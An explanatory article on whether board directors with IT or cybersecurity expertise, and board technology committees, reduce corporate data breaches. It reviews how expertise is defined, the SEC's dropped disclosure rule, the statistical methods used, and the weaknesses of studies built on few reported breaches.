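# Technology-Expert Directors and Corporate Cyber and IT Failures

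## What boards oversee in technology and who counts as an expert

A technology-expert director is a company board member with education or work experience in information technology (IT) or cybersecurity. Boards have traditionally drawn most of their members from general management, finance and law. As companies came to depend on their computer systems, investors, consultants and some regulators began urging boards to recruit technology experts or set up a standing technology committee, hoping to make technical failures rarer and less costly. These failures include customer data theft, ransomware attacks and outages not caused by an attacker. Researchers have tested the idea using breach records, share prices, audit findings and interviews, but they define "expert" differently, so comparing their results requires knowing whom each study counted.

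### How cyber risk reaches the board

A board oversees the managers who run a company. It usually has around ten members, most of them outsiders with other commitments, and meets a handful of times a year. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one who fails, monitors management on the shareholders' behalf, and advises it on strategy. In the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, applies this division of labour to cybersecurity: the board agrees with management how much risk the company will accept, and management turns that decision into controls, budgets and procedures. If an expert on the board makes breaches rarer, it must therefore be by influencing other people's work, for instance when the board approves a budget or replaces the security chief.

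The chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the company's security programme, knows the most about its defences. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of directors and security executives by Lowry, Vance and Vance, places the typical CISO two or more layers below the chief executive, often under the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT as a whole. CISOs in the sample reported to the board once a year, once a quarter or, in some companies, every two months. Executives at that level do not usually bypass the chain of command in this way. The arrangement is also awkward for the board, because most of what it knows about the CISO's performance comes from the CISO or from a CIO who has a budget to defend.

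Boards do their detailed work in committees, and cyber risk often goes to the audit committee, whose main business is the company's financial statements. Some companies give it to a risk or technology committee instead. Nolan and McFarlan made an early case for the technology committee in *Information Technology and the Board of Directors* (2005). They sorted companies by how badly they need their existing systems to stay up and how much they need new technology to compete. A company with little need for either can tolerate a 12-hour interruption. An airline loses business within a minute of its reservation system failing, but may have little need for novel systems. Nolan and McFarlan thought the audit committee was enough for both of these companies, with an IT expert to help it question management. They recommended a separate technology committee only for companies that relied on new technology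 to compete, with at least one IT expert on it if the company also could not tolerate downtime.

This case for technology committees was based on the two professors' observation of companies, not on outcome data, and it had more to do with strategy than with security. Companies that followed the advice would tend to be in the middle of large technology projects, with more new systems and more ways for those systems to fail. This affects any comparison of breach rates between companies with and without such a committee, because the two groups would differ even if the committee did nothing.

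### The case for an expert, and the case against

A main argument for having an expert on the board is that they can ask better follow-up questions. Any director can use a checklist to ask whether the company installs security updates promptly. Suppose the CISO answers that it installs 95 percent of critical updates within 30 days. A former security chief would ask which machines did not get the other 5 percent in time, and whether the company's inventory lists all its machines. A director without that background may not know whether 95 percent is good.

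The same knowledge should help directors judge reports that reach the board through the CISO and CIO, who both gain from looking competent. Someone who has written such reports knows what their writers are tempted to leave out. NACD argues that expertise makes a board more independent, because it does not have to rely entirely on management's assessment of itself. Experts also bring contacts. A former CISO may know which incident-response firms are good and who might be available to fill the company's security post.

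Supporters of technology-expert directors often point to the precedent of financial experts. Lowry, Vance and Vance cite many studies that associate financial expertise with more reliable financial reporting. The parallel is reasonable but imperfect. An accountant on the audit committee can check the company's figures against codified rules, but Nolan and McFarlan observed in 2005 that nothing comparable existed for IT. Security frameworks have since filled part of the gap, though a company can follow one faithfully and still suffer a breach.

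However, an expert is only one director on a board of ten, and takes a seat that someone with wider experience could have filled. An expert's knowledge also goes out of date. Proudfoot and Madnick (2026), in *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity*, quote a director who lives in Silicon Valley and serves as the technology specialist on several boards: "I have a hard time keeping up with it." If the other nine directors defer to the expert and stop asking about security, the board may examine the subject less than it did before. NACD asks boards to consider that risk before they recruit, and also whether creating one specialist seat will lead to demands for others.

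Drawing on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives, Proudfoot and Madnick conclude that adding cyber experts is the wrong use of a board's effort. They want directors to concentrate on choosing good security executives, watching them under pressure in real and simulated incidents, and replacing those who do badly. Outside consultants can supply the technical knowledge. This is a serious alternative, but it depends largely on whether a generalist can tell a good CISO from one who is merely persuasive. Proudfoot and Madnick believe that directors' own executive careers equip them to judge. A sceptic would answer that a calm, fluent CISO can look good in a simulated attack even if the backups do not work, and that a board without expertise will have the same trouble judging the consultants.

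### Four kinds of expert

Each of these four hypothetical directors counts as a technology expert under at least one definition in use: a banker who earned a computer science degree in 1985 but never worked in the field, a retail executive who ran a department-store chain's IT for a decade, a career chief information security officer, and a lawyer who has no technical training but also sits on a software company's board.

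NightDragon and Diligent's *State of Cyber Awareness in the Board Room Report* (2023) is the source of the most widely quoted figure. It sorts the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, into four tiers by the best-qualified person on the board. The top tier requires a current or former CISO, or someone who has been CIO or chief executive of a company that sells cybersecurity services. The retail executive falls into the second tier, with chief technology officers and senior IT managers. The lawyer qualifies for the third tier through the seat at the software company, and completing some cyber education would also be enough. The scheme has no obvious place for the banker, although a researcher who identified experts by their university degrees would count the banker as one.

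The difference between the retail executive and the security chief is easy to underrate. Lowry, Vance and Vance point out that security is a separate discipline, often in conflict with the IT function. IT departments get credit for launching systems and keeping them running, while security staff ask for delays and restrictions. A study that counts any IT background therefore tests something different from one that counts security careers. Which background is more relevant also depends on the failure, and the retail executive may well be the better director to have when the risk is a botched software migration.

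Other counts draw on different sources. WSJ Pro, the Wall Street Journal's professional arm, reviewed the work histories of S&P 500 directors in 2022, according to the recruitment firm The McCormick Group. Lowry, Vance and Vance read the proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, of 1,000 companies drawn at random from the Russell 3000, a much broader index. Proudfoot and Madnick cite an unnamed study of people who sit on boards' cybersecurity committees. NACD's *Survey Results Part One*, a survey run with WSJ Pro, asked directors about their own boards. The newest figure covers what the 100 largest US companies disclose. The accounting firm EY published it in October 2025, and NACD quotes it in its handbook.

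| Source | Population | What qualifies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NightDragon and Diligent | S&P 500 boards, 2023 | CISO, or CIO or chief executive of a security company | 12% of boards |
| NightDragon and Diligent | Same | The above, or another senior technology executive | 43% of boards |
| NightDragon and Diligent | Same | The above, or a looser link such as a seat on an IT company's board | 95% of boards |
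| WSJ Pro, in The McCormick Group | 4,621 S&P 500 directors, 2022 | Cybersecurity work within the past decade | 86 directors (1.9%) |
| Lowry, Vance and Vance | 1,000 Russell 3000 companies, 2019 | Company discloses a director with cybersecurity or related skills and experience | 14.7% of companies |
| Proudfoot and Madnick | 239 cybersecurity committee members at 62 firms | Formal education; training or certificate; practical experience | 1; 5; 16 members |
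| NACD survey | 472 directors, before the 2023 disclosure rule | The respondent's own judgement | More than 75% of boards |
| EY, in NACD's handbook | Fortune 100 companies, 2025 | Company seeks cyber expertise, or cites it in a biography | 86% of companies |

The table's 12 percent and 86 percent figures are not comparable, so they don't show a rise over two years. The figures at the bottom are self-reported by directors and companies, and EY's definition includes companies that only list cybersecurity among the skills they look for. Counts of directors who have had careers in security are low and fairly consistent. If each of WSJ Pro's 86 directors sat on a different board, they would cover about 17 percent of the companies in the index. This consistency makes the 12 percent figure somewhat more credible, even though it comes from an investor in cybersecurity companies and a seller of software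 for boards, both of which stand to gain if boards feel they lack expertise.

Almost no directors qualify as experts under the strictest definition, which counts only current or former CISOs. In 2023, six such people sat on the boards of seven S&P 500 companies. The search firm Spencer Stuart told NightDragon and Diligent that only 4 percent of new S&P 500 directors in each of the preceding three years had real cyber experience, although the share of nominating-committee chairs looking for it had risen from 8 to 19 percent in one year.

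Perhaps most surprisingly, at most 22 of the 239 committee members, or 9 percent, had any relevant qualification, even though boards had assigned them the subject. A company can have a cybersecurity committee without a cybersecurity expert on it, so studies of committees and studies of expert directors test different things.

### The disclosure rule that the SEC dropped

Regulation nearly created a common definition of cybersecurity expertise. In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring listed companies to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise, both in the annual report and in the proxy statement for board elections. Companies without such a director would not have had to disclose anything.

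The SEC declined to define expertise and instead gave companies an open list of things to consider: past work in security, such as being a security officer or business continuity planner; a degree or certificate in the subject; and knowledge, skills or "other background". Many people would have qualified under the last item. To avoid deterring candidates, the SEC added a safe harbour under which a named director would carry no greater legal liability than the rest of the board.

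Investor groups supported disclosure. The Council of Institutional Investors told the SEC that shareholders needed the information to cast informed votes, and Lowry and co-authors submitted their own research in support. But Lowry, Vance and Vance also found that letters against outnumbered those in favour by nearly two to one. Many opponents held that cyber risk does not differ in kind from the other risks that directors oversee without special training. Others predicted that disclosure would act as a mandate in practice, and that smaller companies would lose out in the competition for a small pool of candidates. One letter writer warned that companies might take the money for a new director from the security budget. Several worried that hackers or foreign governments would target the people named.

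The commissioners adopted the final rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, without the provision on directors' expertise, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). In the text of the rule, the SEC said opponents had persuaded it that companies design and run their security processes largely at the management level, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee that work effectively without specialist knowledge, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters". The SEC also thought that information about directors' expertise might not be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision, for every company. Investors could rely on the remaining parts of the rule, which require companies to describe how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it. A company that considered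 an expert director necessary would probably say so there.

The passage gives a judgement about how boards work and cites no study of breaches or any other outcome. The research on expert directors can be read as a test of that judgement. Because the decision left researchers with no standard disclosure to collect, they still have to work from directors' biographies and decide for themselves who counts as an expert.

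### Four statistical tools

Most of the quantitative studies use the firm-year, one company observed in one year, as their unit of analysis. Many rely on reported breaches, so they count a breach only if someone detected it, it became public and a database recorded it. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

An **odds ratio** is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 firm-years with an expert director contain a reported breach, against 60 of 1,000 without one. The odds are 40/960, or 0.042, with an expert and 60/940, or 0.064, without, so the odds ratio is 0.65. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a ratio below 1 means that breaches are less common where there is an expert. While breaches are rare, a ratio of 0.65 means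 roughly 35 percent fewer breaches, and the true reduction here is a third. For common events, the odds ratio exaggerates the reduction. If the counts were 400 and 600, the reduction would still be a third, but the odds ratio would be 0.44. The ratio also does not show the absolute difference, which in the original example is two breaches per hundred firm-years.

**Fixed effects.** Imagine a bank that attackers probe constantly and a cement maker that they mostly ignore. The bank has five security incidents a year for five years, appoints an expert director, and then has four a year for the next five. The cement maker has one a year throughout and never appoints anybody. Pool all the firm-years, and those with an expert average 4 incidents while those without average 2.3, so experts look harmful. A fixed-effects model gives each company its own baseline, and usually each year as well:

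incidents = company baseline + year effect + *b* × expert + error

The estimate of *b* now comes from the change within the bank, and the cement maker is used to check whether incidents were falling everywhere. Here *b* is −1. The method removes every stable difference between companies, measured or not, but not differences that change over time. If the bank doubled its security budget in the year it appointed the expert, *b* would include the budget's effect as well as the director's. The method also doesn't rule out reverse causation. A board that appoints an expert after one exceptionally bad year will probably see a better year next, with or without the expert.

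An **instrument** is a variable that changes whether a company has an expert director but affects breaches in no other way. Suppose that some companies happen to have their headquarters near many retired technology executives. Of these companies, 30 percent have an expert director and 5 percent suffer a breach in a given year. Among companies elsewhere, the figures are 10 percent and 6 percent. Location has raised the share with an expert by 20 percentage points and lowered the breach rate by 1 point. If location affects breaches only through the board, the effect of an expert is −1 divided by 0.20, a fall of 5 percentage points, at least for companies whose choice depends on who lives nearby. But places with many retired technology executives also have many security engineers whom local companies can hire, and no statistical test can rule out that location affects breaches this way too.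 The instrument must also have a strong effect on whether companies have an expert director. If location had raised the share with an expert by only 2 points, the same calculation would give a fall of 50 points, which is impossible when only 6 percent of companies suffer a breach.

An **event study** measures how far a share price departs from its expected path around an announcement. If a company's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market falls 1 percent on the day the company discloses a breach, the expected return is −1.2 percent. If the shares fall 4.2 percent instead, the abnormal return is −3 percent, or $300 million for a company worth $10 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to digest it, and then average over many companies. They can compare breached companies that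 had an expert director with those that did not, or look at the day a company announces an expert's appointment. Both approaches measure what investors believed at the time, and investors may be wrong about the damage. The method also cannot separate the effect of the announcement from that of other news, such as poor earnings published the same morning.

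## Board technology committees and reported breaches

Technology committees are easier to count than expert directors, because companies list board committees in their proxy statements, whereas identifying an expert requires judging a director's career. The committees are still rare. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, cite the search firm Spencer Stuart, which found no technology committees in the S&P 500 in 2000, but found them at 7 percent of companies in 2012 and 9 percent in 2015. MIT CISR, a research centre for information systems, reports 12 percent for 2022.

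*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) compared companies with and without a technology committee, using breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a committee were more likely to have a reported breach in any given year.

The excess in reported breaches came mainly from relatively young committees and from breaches with an outside source, such as hacking. The chance of a reported breach fell as a committee became established. Higgs and colleagues see the creation of a committee as a signal that the company can detect and respond to breaches, and they found that investors reacted less negatively to outside attacks at companies that had one.

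### What the committees are for

As in the earlier study, Haislip and colleagues identified committees by searching Audit Analytics, a commercial database, for board committees with "technology" in the name. They then read the proxy statements to confirm that each committee existed. This search would include a drug maker's science and technology committee even if the committee only reviewed research projects, and would miss a bank's cyber-risk committee.

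Harrast and Swaney (2019), in *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?*, read the charters of 50 technology committees and found that fewer than half covered operational IT risk, which includes data breaches. The committees concentrated on the technology in their companies' products. If the committees in the breach studies resemble these 50, more than half of them had no formal duty to oversee security, and those committees probably could not have done much to prevent or find breaches.

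The committees seem to have had some expertise. Price and Lankton (2017) studied the IT committees of 23 Fortune 500 companies, and all but one had at least one member with IT expertise by their definition. The cybersecurity committees that Proudfoot and Madnick cite have the opposite profile, with a clear security mandate but very few qualified members. Results for one kind of committee may therefore not hold for the other.

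### Five breaches

A result of this kind can rest on few breaches. Haislip and colleagues studied 9,633 firm-years between 2005 and 2013 from the S&P 1500, which adds medium-sized and smaller companies to the S&P 500. They took breaches from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US consumer organisation. The list had 634 breaches at 362 organisations, of which 127 matched companies in the index.

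A technology committee existed in 230 of the firm-years. Of the 127 firm-years with a reported breach, 3.9 percent had a committee, against 2.4 percent of the 9,506 firm-years with no reported breach. Since 3.9 percent of 127 is five, the underlying counts must be these:

| | Reported breach | No reported breach | Breach rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology committee | 5 | 225 | 2.2% |
| No technology committee | 122 | 9,281 | 1.3% |

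At a breach rate of 1.3 percent, about three breaches would be expected in 230 firm-years, and there were five. At that rate, chance alone would produce five or more almost one time in five. Haislip and colleagues' own test of the raw shares finds no significant difference (p = 0.25). The odds ratio from these counts is 1.7, but it would have been 1.0 if two of the five breaches had never become known.

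The paper's main result comes from a logistic regression that controls for size, profitability, debt, the presence of a CIO, industry, year and several other factors. The coefficient on having a technology committee is 1.056 (p = 0.006), which means the odds of a reported breach are about 2.9 times as high (*e*^1.056) at a company with a committee as at an otherwise similar company without one.

Adding the controls raises the odds ratio from 1.7 to 2.9. The companies with committees must therefore have looked slightly safer than average on size, industry and the other controls, so that the model predicted about two breaches for them instead of the three implied by the raw comparison. The estimate still depends on the same five breaches. With so few, the ordinary standard error of the coefficient cannot be smaller than 1/√5, or 0.45, which would put the p-value at about 0.02 or higher. Haislip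 and colleagues used a standard error formula that allows for repeated observations of the same company, but such formulas tend to understate the uncertainty when events are this rare.

Haislip and colleagues also tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to have a committee. They used the economist James Heckman's method, which first predicts which companies will have one and then adds a correction term to the breach regression. The coefficient barely changed, at 1.124. But the correction needs valid instruments, which are variables that help predict whether a company has a committee but don't themselves affect breaches. Their instruments included earnings volatility and a measure of low-cost strategy, and firm-years with and without breaches differed significantly on both, though company size may explain some of the difference. Another instrument, belonging to a high-tech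 industry, could easily attract hackers by itself.

Haislip and colleagues also report no breaches at companies that had both a board technology committee and a chief executive or chief financial officer (CFO) with an IT background. They take this as some evidence of successful prevention. The two combinations cover 15 and 25 firm-years, however, and at the ordinary rate of 1.3 percent the expected number of breaches is only about half of one, so a count of zero is uninformative.

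The paper is also inconsistent, as its introduction describes a different sample, of 265 breached companies matched with 265 others. It is not an independent replication, because Pinsker co-wrote both studies. They also use the same breach list and the same method of finding committees, and they cover mostly the same years. The 2.9 is best treated as a second result from much the same evidence.

### How breaches can fall while reports rise

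Haislip and colleagues predicted that companies with board technology committees would report more breaches, reasoning that better oversight finds breaches other companies miss. They predicted that companies whose CFOs have IT expertise would report fewer, reasoning that these CFOs prevent breaches. The data matched both predictions. But if more reports can mean better detection and fewer can mean better prevention, no result could count against expertise. The direction of the association is not very stable either. The 2017 paper linked IT-expert chief executives to more reported breaches, while *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, with data up to 2017, links them to fewer.

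The argument about detection is nevertheless sound as arithmetic. A breach enters the database only after a chain of events:

P(reported breach) = P(breach) × P(someone detects it, given a breach) × P(it becomes public and a database records it, given detection)

The product of the last two terms is the detection rate, the share of breaches that reach the database. Suppose that 2 percent of companies without a committee suffer a breach each year and that the detection rate is 50 percent. In 10,000 firm-years there are then 200 breaches, of which 100 reach the database, so the reported rate is 1 percent. If a committee lowers the breach rate to 1.5 percent but raises the detection rate to 90 percent, 10,000 firm-years with a committee produce 150 breaches, of which 135 reach the database, and the reported rate is 1.35 percent. The committees have prevented 50 breaches, but a researcher who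 sees only the database would find an odds ratio of 1.35 and conclude that committees are associated with more breaches.

The ratio of reported breach rates equals the ratio of actual breach rates multiplied by the ratio of detection rates, which here is 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35. Reported breaches rise whenever detection improves by a larger factor than actual breaches fall.

The same formula limits how much detection can explain, because a detection rate can't exceed 100 percent. If committees leave the number of breaches unchanged, detection can account for an odds ratio of 2.9 only if companies without a committee detect and report about a third of their breaches or fewer. If committees instead halve the number of breaches, that rate must be about 17 percent or lower. Either rate is possible, since nobody knows how many breaches stay hidden. But detection can more easily explain the raw ratio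 of 1.7, which requires a rate of about 60 percent or lower if the number of breaches is unchanged.

There is decent evidence that the links in this chain vary from company to company. On detection, *Cybersecurity in accounting research* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2019) describes a survey-based study by Steinbart and colleagues of the relationship between a company's internal auditors and its security staff. Where the two groups worked well together, the company detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents had done material harm, and reported more weaknesses in its controls, so better supervision made its record look worse. However, the study is about auditors, and a board committee that meets a few times a year is much further from the work of detecting incidents.

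Managers have an obvious reason to keep quiet about cyber-attacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but others later uncovered. According to Haapamäki and Sihvonen's summary, share prices reacted little to the disclosed attacks but fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when a withheld one was uncovered. The paper estimates that managers disclose an attack when investors already believe there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. If that is right, the databases miss serious breaches as well as trivial ones, and a director who insists on disclosure could raise a company's count of reported breaches without any change in its security.

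Bai's *The Role of Audit Committee Cyber Risk Oversight in Data Breach Disclosure* comes closest to observing this effect at board level. Among companies that had suffered a breach, those whose audit committee oversaw cyber risk were more likely to disclose the breach in their SEC filings, and did so sooner. Studying only breached companies separates disclosure from how often breaches happen, but the sample can include only breaches known from some other source. Many of these would have entered a database whatever the company wrote in its filings, so Bai's result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much it inflates breach counts.

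Reported breaches can also fall because a company detects fewer of them. If a company's breach rate stays at 2 percent but its detection rate drops from 50 to 35 percent, perhaps because the committee has lost interest, its reported breach rate falls from 1 to 0.7 percent. A low count at a company with a long-established committee therefore does not prove that its security is good.

### Why the excess fades with age

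Technology committees may be associated with more reported breaches because they improve detection, because companies set them up after an attack, or because companies with committees are bigger targets to begin with. The excess comes mainly from companies with young committees, which helps to distinguish between these explanations, but only to a limited extent.

Better detection alone does not easily explain this finding, because a company that has learned to find breaches should go on finding them, and the excess should last as long as the committee does. Perhaps a new committee orders an inspection that turns up old intrusions all at once, or perhaps detection improves in the first year while prevention, which requires replacing systems and retraining people, takes five. Either addition would make the explanation fit what Higgs and colleagues found, but since it was added to fit those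 data, the same data cannot also confirm it.

The concentration of the excess in outside attacks is also at most weak evidence against the idea that committees work mainly by improving detection. Customers, banks and the police often notice a hack before the company does, whereas misuse by an employee may come to light only if the company is looking for it. Better detection might therefore be expected to increase reports of inside breaches too. But companies' new monitoring tools in those years may have been built mostly to catch intruders, which could explain the concentration.

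If companies set up committees after an attack, that alone would explain the age pattern, even if the committees had no effect on breaches. The attack and the new committee appear close together in the data, and as the committee ages, the company returns to its normal breach rate. Annual data add to the problem because Haislip and colleagues match each year's breaches with that same year's committees. A company that loses customer data in March and forms a committee in September may well count as a company that had a committee and was breached. With only five cases of a breach at a company with a committee, one or two in which the breach came first would be enough to create the excess.

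Boards respond to breaches by adding oversight. Lankton, Price and Karim (2020) examined the audit committee charters of 189 companies and found that those with both a technology committee and a data breach were more likely to list IT oversight among the audit committee's duties. The American Accounting Association's summary of the study, *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, makes clear that these were past breaches. Adding duties to an existing committee is a smaller step than founding a new one, but the study still shows boards reacting as this explanation requires.

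Size, the most obvious reason that companies with committees might be bigger targets, can't explain Haislip and colleagues' result. In their data, the typical company in a breach year had more than six times the assets of the typical company in other years. But their regression controls for assets, and the association between committees and reported breaches was stronger with the controls included. Something they did not measure, such as the amount of customer data a company holds, could still attract attackers and explain the result. If that attraction were permanent, it would not fade as the committee aged.

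Companies that followed Nolan and McFarlan's advice would often be in the middle of a large technology project, whose risks peak and then subside as the committee gets older. Haislip and colleagues also concede that they can't rule out that having a committee leads to more breaches. This is more plausible if committees mainly press for new products and systems, as many of the charters that Harrast and Swaney read suggest.

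Of the three explanations, the one that fits the age pattern with the fewest assumptions is that companies form committees after attacks. It is also possible that committees first detect breaches and later prevent them, and this is the only explanation in which the committees help.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ most in what they imply about the years before the committee existed. This is roughly how a company's reported breaches should look under each of them, compared with similar companies that never form a committee:

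| Explanation | Before the committee | First years | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better detection, then better prevention | Normal | High | Low |
| Committee formed after an attack | High | High if the attack falls in the founding year | Normal |
| Permanently attractive target | High | High | High |
| Risky technology project | Rising | High | Normal |

A comparison of young committees with old ones covers only the last two columns, where three of the four rows look much alike. To fill in the first column, a researcher would need the month each committee was founded and the dates each breach began, was detected and was made public. Removing breaches that came to light before the committee's first meeting would show how much of the excess remains. The date of entry also matters, because an intrusion that began two years before the committee existed and ended in its first month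 is a success for detection.

In *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank examined data with 1,080 breaches. A pooled analysis linked most forms of board expertise and oversight to more breaches, but with fixed effects, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer. Fixed effects would account for companies that are always attractive targets, but not for companies that form a committee after one especially bad year.

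Knowing who discovered each breach would also help show whether companies with technology committees report more breaches because they detect more. Better detection is probably the cause if the excess is limited to breaches that companies found themselves, but not if the excess is in breaches that outsiders discovered, as when a bank traces stolen card numbers to a retailer. The size of the breaches would help too, because a company that is good at detection should catch intruders earlier and lose fewer records each time. Preliminary evidence suggests that breached companies with a technology committee notice the breach sooner. This gives some support to the detection explanation but does not show whether these companies suffer fewer breaches.

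The cleanest comparison would use committees that companies formed for reasons unrelated to their own security. The dissertation *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* reports that after the breaches at the retailer Target and the credit bureau Equifax, other companies changed their preferences for directors with IT skills, although their own risk had not changed. If some of them also set up technology committees in response to the headlines, their later breaches could be studied without the problem that an attack on the company had prompted the committee. However, they might have raised their security budgets at the same time, which would make it hard to separate the committee's effect from the budget's.

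Even with ideal data, too few firms have technology committees for a study to reliably find a moderate effect on breaches. Suppose a committee cuts reported breaches by a quarter, from 1.3 percent of firm-years to just under 1 percent, and has no effect on whether breaches are detected. A study would need roughly 9,000 firm-years with a committee to have an 80 percent chance of finding that reduction at the usual level of significance. Haislip and colleagues had 230, and at the 2022 rate of adoption, the whole S&P 500 supplies about 60 a year.

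## Directors' technical backgrounds and breach rates

A technology committee can consist of people who have never worked in technology, so studies of directors' own backgrounds should be a more direct test of whether expertise helps. Some researchers judge expertise by the other boards that directors sit on, some by the jobs they hold, and some by the degrees they took, so quite different people count as experts from one study to another.

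Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies between 2009 and 2018. They looked at whether the chief executive had worked in an IT function and whether any director also sat on a technology firm's board. In larger companies, compared with smaller ones, the chief executive's IT experience and the board's ties to technology firms both lowered the likelihood of a breach, and each had a stronger effect where the other was present.

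The board measure counts directors' ties to technology firms rather than their technical training. A lawyer with no technical background gives a bank a tie by also sitting on a software company's board, but a career security chief with no other board seat does not. A tie might still help, because a director of a technology firm sees how that firm handles its security and knows whom to call. But very large companies that can attract such directors can probably attract good security staff too.

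The comparison between larger and smaller companies also needs careful reading. Leaving out the chief executive and the control variables, a model of this kind has the form:

log-odds of a breach = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × tie + *d* × (size × tie)

The estimate of *d* is negative, so a tie becomes more favourable as companies get bigger. But ties may not lower the risk at the average company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tie cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 12 to 9 percent at a very large company but raises it from 4 to 6 percent at a smaller one. Then *d* is negative, but the smaller company would be better off without the tie. An earlier version, which Li, Krause and Withers (2023) presented at a conference with data from 2010 to 2019, described the same coefficient differently, saying that large companies suffer more attacks and that IT experience and technology ties weaken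 the link between size and attacks. Even the smaller companies in the sample belong to the Fortune 500, so the result may not apply to an ordinary listed company.

### Chief executives with IT experience

Chief executives usually sit on the board. In 2017, Haislip and colleagues, including Pinsker, linked IT-expert chief executives to more reported breaches. However, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, a later article that Pinsker also co-wrote, links them to fewer.

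For their 2017 paper, Haislip and colleagues used executives' biographies to identify those with a technical background, meaning a degree in computer science, electrical engineering or information systems, or a past job such as CIO or IT consultant. The odds of a reported breach were 1.7 times as high at companies whose chief executive had such a background (coefficient 0.529, p = 0.060) and slightly less than half as high at companies whose chief financial officer did (coefficient −0.766, p = 0.072).

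The published percentages again show how few breaches these estimates are based on. Companies with an IT-expert chief executive had 12 reported breaches in 676 firm-years, compared with about nine expected at the average rate. Companies with an IT-expert finance chief had four in 554, compared with an expected seven. By chance alone, the first group would have 12 or more almost one time in five, and the second would have four or fewer about one time in seven. If three of the 12 breaches had happened at other companies, the raw association for chief executives would have disappeared.

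The later article extends the data from 2013 to 2017. Some of its evidence suggests that the reduction associated with IT-expert chief executives is concentrated in breaches of consumer information. Having a CIO in the top management team is also associated with fewer breaches of every type examined, although the 2017 coefficient was −0.003, practically zero. Only the result for finance chiefs stayed in the same direction.

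The two results for chief executives may be compatible. If IT-expert chief executives were unusually good at detecting breaches in the early years, and other companies caught up later, the difference in reported breaches due to detection would shrink and any benefit from prevention would become visible. New technology is another possible explanation. Wang, Ngai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk* that innovations confuse employees and give attackers more points of entry. They found a weaker link between innovation and breaches where managers had IT expertise and the board had connections with cybersecurity managers. A technically minded chief executive may therefore bring in riskier systems but also run them more safely, so the net effect could vary between periods.

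However, the first estimate was so fragile that it could have reversed without either explanation being true. The longer sample deserves more weight, and Li and colleagues' result for large companies is in the same direction, though the two studies probably share many companies and breaches. Neither study is good evidence about outside directors, because a chief executive can double the security budget or dismiss the CIO, while an outside director with the same background has one vote at a handful of meetings.

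### Directors with several seats

An interlock tie has a drawback, because a director who sits on two boards has less time for each. Hsu and Wang tested this in *Too Busy to Monitor?* (2021), using 11,642 observations of US companies, of which 255 had a security incident reported in the news. They found that companies with busier boards were more likely to have an incident.

They measure busyness by eigenvector centrality, which is high when a company shares directors with other well-connected companies. This roughly amounts to counting interlock ties of every kind, so the finding is in some tension with Li and colleagues' favourable result for technology ties. Both could be true if directors learn enough at technology firms, but not elsewhere, to make up for the lost time.

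But the companies at the centre of the network are also the big, well-known ones that attackers prefer. The coefficient on busyness falls from 6.9 to 3.4 once the model includes the number of employees and board make-up, and better measures of size might well reduce it further. Hsu and Wang tried to correct for this by using total assets and industry as instruments. This method requires that neither affects breaches except through how busy the board is. Haislip and colleagues' regression contradicts this for assets, where doubling a company's assets multiplies the odds of a reported breach by about 1.7. Hsu and Wang's instruments passed a statistical test of strength, but that test cannot detect this fault.

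The association was stronger for incidents caused by insiders than for outside attacks, which gives some support to their interpretation. A company's fame attracts hackers but gives its own employees little extra reason to misuse data, so fame alone would not explain the difference.

The same two researchers' results on board size show how unstable findings of this type can be. Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Exploring the Association between Board Structure and Information Security Breaches*, found fewer breaches at S&P 1500 companies with larger boards from 1997 to 2009. In the 2021 paper, the chance of an incident rises with board size up to about 12 members and then falls. The average board in that sample had nine. A higher share of independent directors was associated with more breaches in the first study but had no significant association with them in the second. Results for expertise, which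 is rare and hard to define, are unlikely to be more consistent than those for board size and independence, which are easy to measure exactly at every company.

### Sitting CIOs as outside directors

A practising CIO from another company most closely matches the director that supporters have in mind. *Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments* covers 17,227 yearly observations of CIOs and their companies between 2005 and 2022. John D'Arcy presented the paper in an online talk at the University of Texas at San Antonio in February 2026. Companies that appointed an outside CIO to their board were significantly less likely to have a breach, while companies whose own CIO joined another board were significantly more likely to have one.

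The conditions under which each effect appeared make both effects more convincing. The appointing company benefited when the CIO's home company emphasised cybersecurity, and also when the home company had suffered a breach, perhaps because its CIO had learned from it. The home company's risk rose when the appointing company paid little attention to security or had a history of breaches, and rose less if the home company had a CISO in its top management team. This pattern would be expected if CIOs do real work on the boards they join, and the security programme at home is neglected unless a CISO is there to manage it.

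Selection could still explain part of the result. A company that recruits an outside CIO may also be spending more on security, and one that takes security seriously may look for a CIO from a company that does too. CIOs probably receive board invitations when their own companies are growing and in the news, which is also when attackers notice those companies.

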